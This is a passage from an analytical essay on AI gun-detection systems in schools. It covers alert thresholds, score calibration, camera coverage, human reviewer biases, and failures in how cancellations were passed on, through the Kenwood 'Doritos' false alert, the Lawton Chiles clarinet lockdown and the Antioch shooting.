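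Each extra alert also creates another message that someone can mishandle. At Kenwood, fifteen people received the alert. District safety staff cancelled it within two minutes, but the principal later sent the original image to a police officer. A false alert sent for review therefore takes ten seconds of a reviewer's time and carries a small chance of an armed stop.

### What a 90% score means

These thresholds are probabilities that a danger is real, but the software produces a score. The score can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the alerts scored 90% are real.

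According to International Business Times UK, the students' complaint alleges that the Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating. If that meant a 90% chance that the student was holding a gun, the rule would justify sending police as long as B was more than a ninth of H, which would be true on almost any values. But the figure might mean something else.

The confidence score might measure how closely the picture matched the software's model of a gun. Rhombus, another camera company, says that when its confidence setting for people and vehicles is 95%, the system identifies a person only if it is at least 95% confident that the movement matches its model of human movement. A close match doesn't necessarily mean that the object is probably a gun, since a toy pistol may match the model almost perfectly.

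Or the figure might hold only for the developer's test images, which probably contained far more guns than a school does. The real chance of a gun could then be about 9 in 100,000, as in the earlier example of a school where one object in 100,000 is a gun. At that probability, sending police without looking would be justified only if B were more than 11,000 times H.

The score might also depend on more than what the object is. According to Matthews, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the student's hand movement, the object's position and the way it reflected light together set off the alert. A high score could correctly indicate that someone is holding something at hip height the way people hold pistols, even if the object is a bag of crisps.

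Baltimore County's records could narrow this down. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification, or fewer than 10 in every 1,000. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of a gun that called for police, no more than about 11 in every 1,000 alerts could have had that score. If the records show 200 in every 1,000, the score is badly calibrated for that purpose, unless most of those alerts were for replicas or police officers' own guns.

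Testing calibration in general is simple. The district groups its alerts into bands by score, finds out what each object was, and compares the share of guns in each band with the scores. If the scores are well calibrated, 40 alerts scored between 90% and 95% should include about 37 guns. The person who records what each object was should not see its score, because they might record a doubtful object as a gun if the software gave it 94%. Swets and colleagues warn that a system's own results must not help decide the truth it is tested against.

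The test is difficult because guns are rare and the thresholds that matter can be very low. If a band contains 300 alerts and no guns, the true share of guns in it is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 alerts without a gun, or 250 days at 12 alerts a day. The test also misses real guns that scored too low to cause an alert, which only a staged test can reveal.

A score calibrated in one place may not be calibrated in another. The simplest reason is a different base rate, which a district can correct for if it knows both rates. Differences in cameras are harder to correct for, because the software may score the same gun differently. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022), a school district's report on its own test, describes a car park camera that produced no detections. The testers thought one miss understandable because the officer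 carrying the rifle was so far away. But the software also missed another officer who drew a weapon and held it up well within the advertised range.

Lowering the threshold in that car park might have helped, but only if the software had detected the gun and given it a low score. Lighting can also cause false alarms. A company spokesperson said the lighting on Allen's bag of Doritos, along with other problems with the image, made it look like a gun.

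Human inspectors vary between sites too. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens, some of them cracked, to 17 bases for technicians to inspect. Swets and colleagues report that average accuracy at the bases ranged from 0.95 to 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Technicians at the same base performed similarly. They decided for themselves how much evidence to require before reporting a crack, and their false alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. False alarm rates for gun alerts could vary as widely if two districts gave their reviewers no common standard.

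Calibration can also change at a single site, for example when a vendor updates its software or a school replaces its cameras. A district that relies on scores has to repeat the test after each change. It would be safer still to show reviewers the local record instead of the score, for instance that 2 of the last 500 alerts in this score range were guns.

### What no threshold could fix at Antioch

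A lower threshold can catch a gun that a camera recorded but the software scored too low. It doesn't help if no camera recorded the gun. People disagree about which of these happened at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student killed a schoolmate while Omnilert's software was running.

Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the gun was not visible because of where it and the shooter were, and that the system had not failed to recognise it. If he is right, changing the threshold would have made no difference. Amanda Musa reported for CNN that district officials said the shooter was too far from the cameras. In that case, the gun may have been in the picture but too small, and a lower threshold might have produced an alert, along with many more for distant phones and umbrellas.

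The company also points out that the same camera later sent an alert when police drew their guns, according to WPLN. This shows that the software was running and the threshold was low enough to detect a gun in plain view, but not whether the student's pistol was ever in the picture. Anyone with the recordings could investigate by running them through the software again at lower and lower thresholds. If an alert for the student's gun appeared at some setting, the threshold mattered. Otherwise, the cause lay in the camera, its position or the software's ability to detect the gun at all.

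In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the attack, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, NewsChannel 5 reported. Henin alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the software. Omnilert blames the district's decision about which cameras would run it. Both accounts concern coverage, and a school could have the same gap even with perfect software and a very low alert threshold.

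The student went into a restroom and then walked to the nearby cafeteria, where the shooting began. Unless the gun was out during that short walk and in view of a camera running the software, the first image of it would have come when the shooting started or moments before. An alert at that point might still have helped get medical care to the wounded sooner, but it would have given police almost no chance to prevent the attack.

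Camera coverage also limits how much a lower threshold can achieve. In the earlier example, half of attackers show a gun to a covered camera and the software detects 95% of those guns, so it warns of 47.5% of attacks. Lowering the threshold until the software detects 99% of those guns would raise the share to only 49.5%. Adding cameras so that 60% of attackers show a gun to one, with the threshold unchanged, would raise it to 57%.

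Nashville's district has since added Omnilert to more cameras and brought in another gun detection system for its middle and high schools. False alarms increase roughly in proportion to the number of cameras. At Baltimore County's rate of 12 a day from 9,500 cameras, every 1,000 cameras added would produce about 460 more false alarms a year.

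## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes alerted police to a man in camouflage with a suspected rifle pointed down a hallway at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). Police rushed to the school, which went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look, the rifle might be a band instrument. It was a clarinet, carried by a student who had dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day and was hiding in the band room with other students.

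ZeroEyes, whose analysts check each image before alerting anyone, stood by the decision. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school", and said the student looked like "a shooter about to do something bad". The superintendent told a parent the system had worked as intended, according to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). The principal's letter to families mentioned an automated system but no human reviewer, and asked parents to warn their children about pretending to have a weapon. The student told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet. Jacobs concluded in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the human check had apparently failed. The district pays ZeroEyes $250,000 and gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats.

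Whether the reviewer made a mistake depends on the reviewer's instructions. Alaimo said that school and police officials want an alert if there is even "a fraction of a doubt", and a reviewer who applies that standard should forward an image of a clarinet that might be a gun. But ZeroEyes promises customers that an alert from its analysts means a real threat, and it cannot keep that promise if it forwards doubtful cases. The second look also suggests that the evidence needed to clear the student was available within minutes. News 6 reports that it came from the school's security cameras, which the company could have checked before sending the alert.

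Reviewers can only remove alerts, so they cannot catch a gun that the software overlooks. The protection they add depends on how often they confirm harmless objects as guns and how often they dismiss real guns. No gun detection company appears to publish either rate, so the best evidence comes from similar work, such as radiology, pathology and airport screening.

### Agreeing with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement against one's own evidence, and complacency is lax monitoring of a machine. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace both to a lack of attention. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, which summarises their work, adds that both tend to increase when the workload is heavy and the stakes are high. When people review gun alerts, the stakes are always high and the workload is sometimes heavy.

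*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that put people under time pressure much like an alert reviewer's. The researchers showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures, where the right answer was visible, about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

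Those rates are probably too low for gun alerts, because participants answered before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on an AI if they have to decide first. Someone reviewing a gun alert knows before deciding that the software has flagged a possible gun, and the picture may come with a box drawn around the object.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is a poor measure of how often people reject a correct alert, and so is weak evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The calculation seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. It covers 516 trials for the cadets, which is about the number of easy pictures on which they received any AI advice.

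Experts also give way to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as the key threshold. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a correct judgement 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

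Automation bias may be less common in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four studies without it had experts doing tasks from their own jobs, as did the three with the weakest evidence of it. Many of the others used online workers who had little reason to care about the answer. ZeroEyes' reviewers are military and police veterans who know guns well, so they are more like the experts than the online workers.

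Reviewers also have good reason to distrust the software. People tend to notice fewer failures in reliable systems, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, but gun detection software raises far more false alarms than true ones. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of phones and umbrellas is unlikely to believe the next alert just because the software sent it. The clarinet may have got through simply because it looked like a rifle in that image.

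### Tiring of false alarms

Frequent false alarms can lead reviewers to dismiss real ones. In the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used the term "false alarm effect" for the loss of response that follows false warnings. Hospitals call a similar problem alarm fatigue.

The best-known count of hospital alarms comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), in which Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million. Most were silent messages on a screen, but about 187 per bed per day made a sound. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

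That study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses reacted to them. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore alarms or wrongly switch them off, and that US regulators have linked deaths to alarm fatigue. Responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that nobody has established how much fatigue a given number of alarms causes, and that researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue.

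Gun alerts in Baltimore County are even more likely to be false than the heart alarms. But a nurse has to leave a patient to deal with an alarm, while a gun reviewer has no other task to interrupt. The hospital evidence is a good reason to limit the number of alerts, but it doesn't show what the limit should be.

### Missing what hardly ever appears

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if no alarm has annoyed them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

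Experienced professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the same cancers.

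People miss even more items when those items are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a game in which they search luggage for forbidden items, found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Fewer than one in 2,500 of the objects that Omnilert's staff review in Baltimore County are guns that require police. The staff forward only 4% of the objects, and fewer than 1% of those require police. ZeroEyes told the Post that it had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, or about one a day for the whole company, so an individual analyst could go weeks without seeing one.

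Gun-detection software has already found the suspicious object, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a cluttered picture as a baggage screener does, but that may not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants first picked the item that looked most like the target and then judged whether it was the target. The extra misses that occur when targets are rare reappeared at the second step, which is the one a gun reviewer performs.

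Automation bias makes reviewers confirm too many alerts, while alarm fatigue and the rarity of real threats make them dismiss too many. These tendencies don't cancel out, because they can affect different alerts. The same reviewer could confirm an alert for a clarinet that fills the frame and dismiss one for a pistol that shows as a dark smudge beside someone's leg.

### Three seconds or sixty

ShotSpotter's reviewers have up to 60 seconds to judge a six-second recording, so they can play it several times. Omnilert says its staff can verify a gun "in as little as three seconds" and start a response two seconds later.

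In three seconds, a reviewer can recognise an obvious gun in a still image but can't open another camera or watch a longer clip, even though Omnilert advertises its clips as a source of extra context. The figure is a best case from sales material, so reviewers may well take longer over difficult images. A buyer should ask for the typical review time, especially on alerts that reviewers wrongly confirmed.

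Twelve extra seconds would add about 10% to the two minutes or so that police took to reach Kenwood. That delay would do little harm if the picture shows a student walking down a hallway with a long object, as at Lawton Chiles, but a lot if someone is already firing, as at Antioch. Reviewers could therefore confirm at once if they see a person shooting or aiming at somebody, and otherwise take up to 15 seconds to look at video or a second camera.

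Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Extra time helps most when reviewers use it to look at new evidence instead of the same picture.

### What ShotSpotter's reviewers remove

The main argument for human review is that it screens out a large number of alerts. The New York City Comptroller found that ShotSpotter's review centre dismisses most of the sounds the company's sensors pick up as something other than gunfire, so they never reach the police. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff may be cutting about 300 alerts a day to 12. Reviewers can also add information that the software lacks. ZeroEyes says its staff can tell police that a weapon is an airsoft or BB gun, so officers know before they arrive that it probably isn't lethal.

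But a reviewer who dismissed everything would remove every false alarm, so it also matters how many real dangers reviewers dismiss. New York is one of the few places with figures on this. The Comptroller's monthly counts for Manhattan in 2022 add up to 57 shootings that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed, compared with 1,518 alerts the company sent.

The 57 should be compared with confirmed shootings, and most of the 1,518 alerts were not confirmed. In the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled across the city, police confirmed 17% and 20% of alerts. If the same rates held in Manhattan all year, police confirmed roughly 260 to 300 alerts there, and the company dismissed 57 of about 340 confirmed shootings that its sensors had picked up, or about one in six.

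That is a rough estimate. Some of the unconfirmed alerts were probably real shootings, and the 57 include sounds that the software dismissed without a reviewer, both of which would make the true share lower. The 57 also leave out any shooting that nobody reported afterwards, which would make it higher. Still, one in six is far higher than the 2% of real guns that reviewers wrongly cleared in the earlier made-up example, and close to the 15% at which review stopped being better than sending police at once. Unlike in the camera example, though, police learned of all 57 shootings by some other route, so the dismissals may have delayed the response by a few minutes rather than prevented it.

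### Two reviewers, one picture

In theory, requiring a second reviewer to confirm each alert would prevent most mistaken dispatches, as long as the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 false alerts and each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 5% of them, or 50. If police go only when both reviewers confirm, they would respond to about 5% of those 50, or two or three.

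Their mistakes won't be independent if both look at the same cropped image. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 images look so much like guns that any reviewer would confirm 90% of them. The other 950 are easy, and a reviewer wrongly confirms only 5 of those. A single reviewer still confirms 50 in all, but the second reviewer now agrees with nearly all of the mistakes:

| Rule for sending police | False alerts confirmed if mistakes are independent | False alerts confirmed if both see the same crop |
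|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50 | 50 |
| Both must confirm | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| Either can confirm | 97.5 | 59.5 |

The second reviewer removes about 47 of the 50 mistakes in the first case and fewer than 10 in the second case. Giving that reviewer better evidence would help far more than adding reviewers. If the second reviewer watched a video and confirmed only 30% of the lookalikes, about 14 false alerts would get through. It would take 12 reviewers looking at the same crop to do as well.

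Requiring two confirmations also means missing more real guns. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 2% of them and the mistakes are independent, the two together dismiss almost 4%. Letting either reviewer confirm would cut that to 0.04% but produce nearly twice as many false alarms as a single reviewer. Both effects are smaller when the reviewers see the same crop, because they tend to miss the same half-hidden pistols.

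Agreement between reviewers can therefore be misleading. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that when several people check the same machine suggestion, their rate of agreement may overstate the quality of their work. A vendor that reports 98% agreement among its reviewers has shown that they usually see the same thing in an image, but they may all be mistaking a clarinet for a rifle.

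A reviewer's knowledge of the school can matter as much as the images. Camouflage and a tactical vest would normally make a gun more likely, but they are almost no evidence of one on a dress-up day. Two company reviewers in another state probably wouldn't have known about the dress-up day, but a school secretary would have. Even reviewers who see much the same images sometimes disagree usefully, as when the district's safety staff correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert.

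### Designing the review step

Showing reviewers video instead of a still is probably the easiest improvement. A clarinet held like a rifle in one frame may be at the student's side a second later, and a phone mistaken for a gun may light up. Video adds a few seconds per alert and takes away some privacy, since company staff see more of students who have done nothing wrong. Opening a second camera takes a little more time and privacy.

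A second reviewer is worth having only if that person judges the picture before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Otherwise, a verdict of "gun" influences the second reviewer much as the software's alert influenced the first. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding a second reviewer reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the two people in the second experiment worked together, which may be why misses didn't fall. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, so a second desk is expensive. A company could save money by using the second reviewer only for alerts that the first finds unclear, but then nobody would check the mistakes that the first reviewer felt sure about.

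Planting test alerts makes targets less rare for reviewers. Airports already do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners when they have found one. Screeners who do badly get more training. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that all contained a T, with feedback afterwards, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without noticeably raising false alarms. In a further experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target was greater the more often it appeared in the planted trials. A programme that plants only rifles would therefore probably do little to help screeners find small pistols.

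Some evidence weighs against planting test cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which only one of seven remedies worked. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two readers.

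Planted alerts are still useful because they also measure how accurate the reviewers are. Adding six gun images a day to the roughly 300 objects that the software may flag in Baltimore County would produce about 180 tests a month. If reviewers missed none of them, their true miss rate for such images would probably be below about 2%. The set should also include harmless lookalikes, such as musical instruments, tools and umbrellas, because a test made up only of guns can't show whether reviewers mistake harmless objects for guns. The main risk is that a planted alert reaches the police, so the software has to stop anyone from forwarding it.

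A lone reviewer who receives 100 alerts an hour and spends 10 seconds on each is busy 28% of the time, so more than a quarter of alerts arrive while the reviewer is handling another. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer is busy 83% of the time and a queue will often form. Longer reviews therefore require more staff, fewer alerts or both. Too little work may also be a problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on rare and common targets and concluded that they missed the rare ones mainly because their attention wandered. Short shifts and regular breaks may help with both problems, though they require more handovers and a bigger payroll.

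Some misses happen because people answer too fast. In laboratory search tasks, people who can take back their last answer catch some of these misses. A button that reopens a dismissed alert would let reviewers do the same, and it would take very little work to add.

Making one answer take more effort than the other can bias reviewers. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that they were told an AI had taken from company reports. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. If a gun reviewer can confirm with one tap but has to write an explanation to cancel, the company should expect more false alarms to reach schools. Cancelling and confirming should take equal effort, and any explanation can wait until afterwards.

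Reviewers also need to be free to cancel alerts without fear of blame. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that people who believe seconds are critical will "err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Their employer may reinforce that tendency. A reviewer who dismisses a real gun could lose their job and have to live with the consequences, whereas a company co-founder publicly defended the decision to forward the clarinet alert. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, though it was only 75 pence.

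Removing blame altogether would also protect careless reviewers. A company can avoid that by judging them on their record over hundreds of planted alerts, including harmless ones, rather than on a single case that reached the news. It can also give reviewers a third button for "can't tell", which sends the alert to someone with a better view, such as a staff member at the school.

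## Passing an alert on and cancelling it

At Kenwood High School in Maryland, the school district's reviewers correctly cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes. Armed police still stopped four students there about 17 minutes later, because the alert had reached people who did not receive the cancellation.

### The stop at Kenwood High School

On the evening of Monday 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside the school for a ride home from football practice. Their coach had given them Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged something in one student's hand as a gun. The student was Taki Allen. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that its monitoring staff thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the alert to the district within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location.

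Baltimore County Public Schools published the times of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to the district for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a county police officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
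| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The cancellation came before the search. The district, Omnilert and the state inspector general for education all give this order, although a later CBS News report, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, lists the cancellation after the search.

The inspector general investigated after several people complained about the system, and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to zoom in. Investigators found that anyone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching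 the video, trying to contact safety staff and hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

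The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials on 17 November 2026, alleging false arrest and negligence, among other things. No court has yet tested their claims. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint alleges that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The department sent officers at 7:21 p.m. Simpson (2026) gives the complaint's account of the stop in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, searched them and their backpacks, and found no weapon.

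Other accounts of the search differ. CBS News says police detained all four students but searched only one. The principal's letter to families, quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, also mentions a search of one person. But WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* describes body-camera footage of officers handcuffing and searching "the students". Nobody appears to dispute that officers drew their guns.

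A more important disagreement is over whether the principal knew about the cancellation. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode it. District officials and the inspector general say the principal did not know. The complaint alleges that the principal did not acknowledge the cancellation notice, which fits both versions. Depending on which version is true, either the district had not made clear who could override a cancellation or the notice was too easy to miss.

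People also disagree about how much the object looked like a gun. Omnilert's spokesperson said that most people would take it for one even after learning that it wasn't, but the company will not release the image, citing its privacy policy. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, reports that one of the students' lawyers claimed all the officers had photos of Allen holding the bag.

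### Why the police came anyway

Under the district's procedure, its Department of School Safety decides whether an alert is real, and principals receive copies "for awareness purposes". But the copy shows someone on school grounds who appears to be holding a gun, so a principal who hasn't seen a cancellation will naturally want to act.

Even very careful recipients would sometimes act on a cancelled alert, because the county sends so many copies. The students' lawyer reports 12 false alerts a day. If 12 of the 15 recipients get each alert only for awareness, the county sends about 52,600 such copies of false alerts a year. If one copy in 100,000 led somebody to call the police about a cancelled alert, it would happen about once every two years. The Kenwood stop came roughly two years after the district adopted Omnilert. Cutting the awareness copies from 12 to 2 per alert would reduce the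 expected rate to one such call in 11 years, even if recipients were no more careful.

The district itself was not clear about who should have called the police. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by telling the school resource officer. On the Thursday after the stop, the spokesperson corrected this, saying that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff, the Baltimore Banner reported. If the spokesperson had the rule wrong, a principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun could easily have it wrong too.

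Three people cancelled the alert, but none of them seems to have been responsible for making sure the school knew. After that, the principal, the resource officer and the precinct could each assume that someone else would check or had already done so. According to the complaint, the officer texted the principal afterwards that it had been a bag of chips, and the principal replied with laughter and "thanks for checking". The principal may have meant only to ask the officer to look into the alert, but the message had become a report of a person with a weapon when it reached patrol officers.

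The software automatically sent a cancellation notice to the alert's original recipients, but the officers who went to the school had not seen it, according to the complaint. They were responding to a telephone call to the precinct, which probably looked like a new report rather than an alert the police department already knew about. But a county police officer had helped cancel that alert 15 minutes before the department sent anyone.

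The students' lawyer asks why none of the ten police recipients stopped the response. If the same ten people receive every alert in the county, each gets about 24 messages a day, nearly all of them false alerts or their cancellations, and may have stopped reading them closely. All ten may also have read the cancellation, considered the matter closed and never heard that a precinct was sending cars to Kenwood.

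Zooming in on the picture, as the inspector general described, could explain why the principal missed the cancellation if the picture was open when the notice arrived at 7:06 p.m. But if, as the complaint alleges, the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, the notice was already on the phone. The principal would then have missed it for some other reason, perhaps because it was a separate text message and not part of the alert. The screenshot made things worse because it did not change when someone cancelled the alert.

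The copies would also have been a poor safeguard if the safety staff had cancelled an alert about a real gun. Police reached Kenwood 19 minutes after the software sent its alert, so if Allen had been holding a gun, the principal's report would probably have come too late to help.

### Hawaii's 38-minute correction

On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was approaching. The employee who sent the warning during a drill believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies, investigated the error and the delay in correcting it.

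The FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) gives 8:07 a.m. as the time of the warning. The US Pacific Command, the military headquarters responsible for telling Hawaii about real missiles, quickly confirmed that there was no missile. Civil Beat's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) reports that state officials cancelled the warning at 8:12 a.m. The cancellation stopped the broadcasts and any further text messages, but it did not notify people who had already received the warning and were looking for shelter.

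The first official correction came on social media at 8:20 a.m., according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. At 8:26 a.m., state officials called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the national system that carries such alerts, but nobody answered. They got through at 8:30 a.m., and a FEMA official helped them write a new message. The new message went out at 8:45 a.m., 38 minutes after the warning and 33 minutes after the cancellation.

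Hawaii's officials knew within minutes that the alert was false, as the Kenwood reviewers did, but they were uncertain how to send a correction, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. They had to ask for help and write the message while people feared for their lives. Officials can prepare a correction in advance, and Hawaii's could have sent one at 8:12 a.m. if it had been ready.

A cancel button can stop messages that have not yet gone out, but it can't recall a warning that people have already heard. In a discussion of the emergency broadcast system, Radio World asked whether cancelling a message that had already aired should automatically send a new one telling the public to disregard it. Some alert software may not have a cancel button. *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general,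 found that FEMA did not require local agencies' commercial alert software to have preview or cancel functions.

Omnilert's system did better than Hawaii's in one respect, because it automatically sent the cancellation to the original recipients. In Hawaii, the people who acted on the warning had received it directly, so one message through the same channels could have corrected it. The officers who acted at Kenwood had heard about the gun third-hand, so a notice to the original recipients would not reach them unless someone passed it on.

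### One person in charge of each alert

For every alert, one person should decide whether to involve the police, and everyone who receives the alert should know who that is. Others can advise, but only that person should confirm or cancel it. That person should also make sure the school knows the result. A call from the safety office to the principal at 7:07 p.m. would probably have prevented the stop at Kenwood.

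Sending alerts to fewer people would also help. Charles County, Maryland, which also uses Omnilert, sends them only to its security team. The county's director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts" and that limiting who sees an alert can prevent miscommunication. The team usually sends the principal a picture of the student and asks who it is. This draws on the principal's knowledge of the school without making the principal decide whether to call the police.

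The director said Charles County had had no false positives. That presumably means no mistaken police responses, since the director also described contacting parents about toy weapons. Baltimore County's district is much larger, as its spokesperson noted, but 12 alerts a day is only one every two hours. One duty officer could decide on all of them if someone covered nights and breaks.

Limiting copies of an alert has a drawback when the gun is real, because people in the building need to lock their doors at once. In 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The company that supplied the school's alert system said its logs showed a lockdown alert at 11:32 a.m., one minute before he entered, Good Morning America reported. The company said the system sent 91 urgent notifications, 68 text messages and 136 emails within seconds.

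A Texas House committee investigating the attack had raised problems with the alert system and noted that at least one teacher inside the school received the alert. The company's logs can prove that messages went out but not that teachers read them in time. Similarly, Omnilert's statement that everyone who received the Kenwood alert "was notified" of its cancellation does not show that they read the notice in time.

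A reasonable compromise would be to send new alerts only to the person in charge, and to warn the whole school as soon as that person confirms one. A two-minute review, like the one at Kenwood, would delay the warning to teachers about a real gun by two minutes. But if the picture shows someone firing or aiming at a person, the company's reviewer should warn everyone immediately.

### Cancelling through every channel

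A cancellation should go through every channel that the alert used, such as text message, app and telephone. Anyone who forwards an alert should also have to forward the cancellation, because the software can't track whom they told.

Ideally, people would have no reason to forward pictures. An alert could link to a page that shows its current status and, if the alert is cancelled, prints "cancelled" across the picture so that the word appears in any later screenshot. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. That would help most if the app also marked cancelled pictures.

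Recipients should have to acknowledge a cancellation, and the person in charge should call anyone who hasn't done so within about two minutes. At one alert per school every two weeks, this would be a small burden on principals. Police officers who receive every alert in the county would have to acknowledge 12 a day, which is another reason to send them only confirmed alerts.

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News in 2026 that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That is a good rule for anyone looking at the same picture again. In the earlier hypothetical comparison of review and immediate dispatch, only about one cancelled alert in 10,000 would involve a real gun. Sending armed police to cancelled alerts would therefore be worthwhile only if the good done by a warranted response were about 10,000 times the harm done by an unwarranted one.

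At those rates, however, Baltimore County has enough alerts that such a mistake would happen about once every two years. Recipients who think a cancellation is wrong therefore need a number to call so that the person in charge can look again. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns* recommends requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule should not apply to people who have seen a gun themselves, because they have new evidence and should call 911 immediately.

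### Checking before police leave

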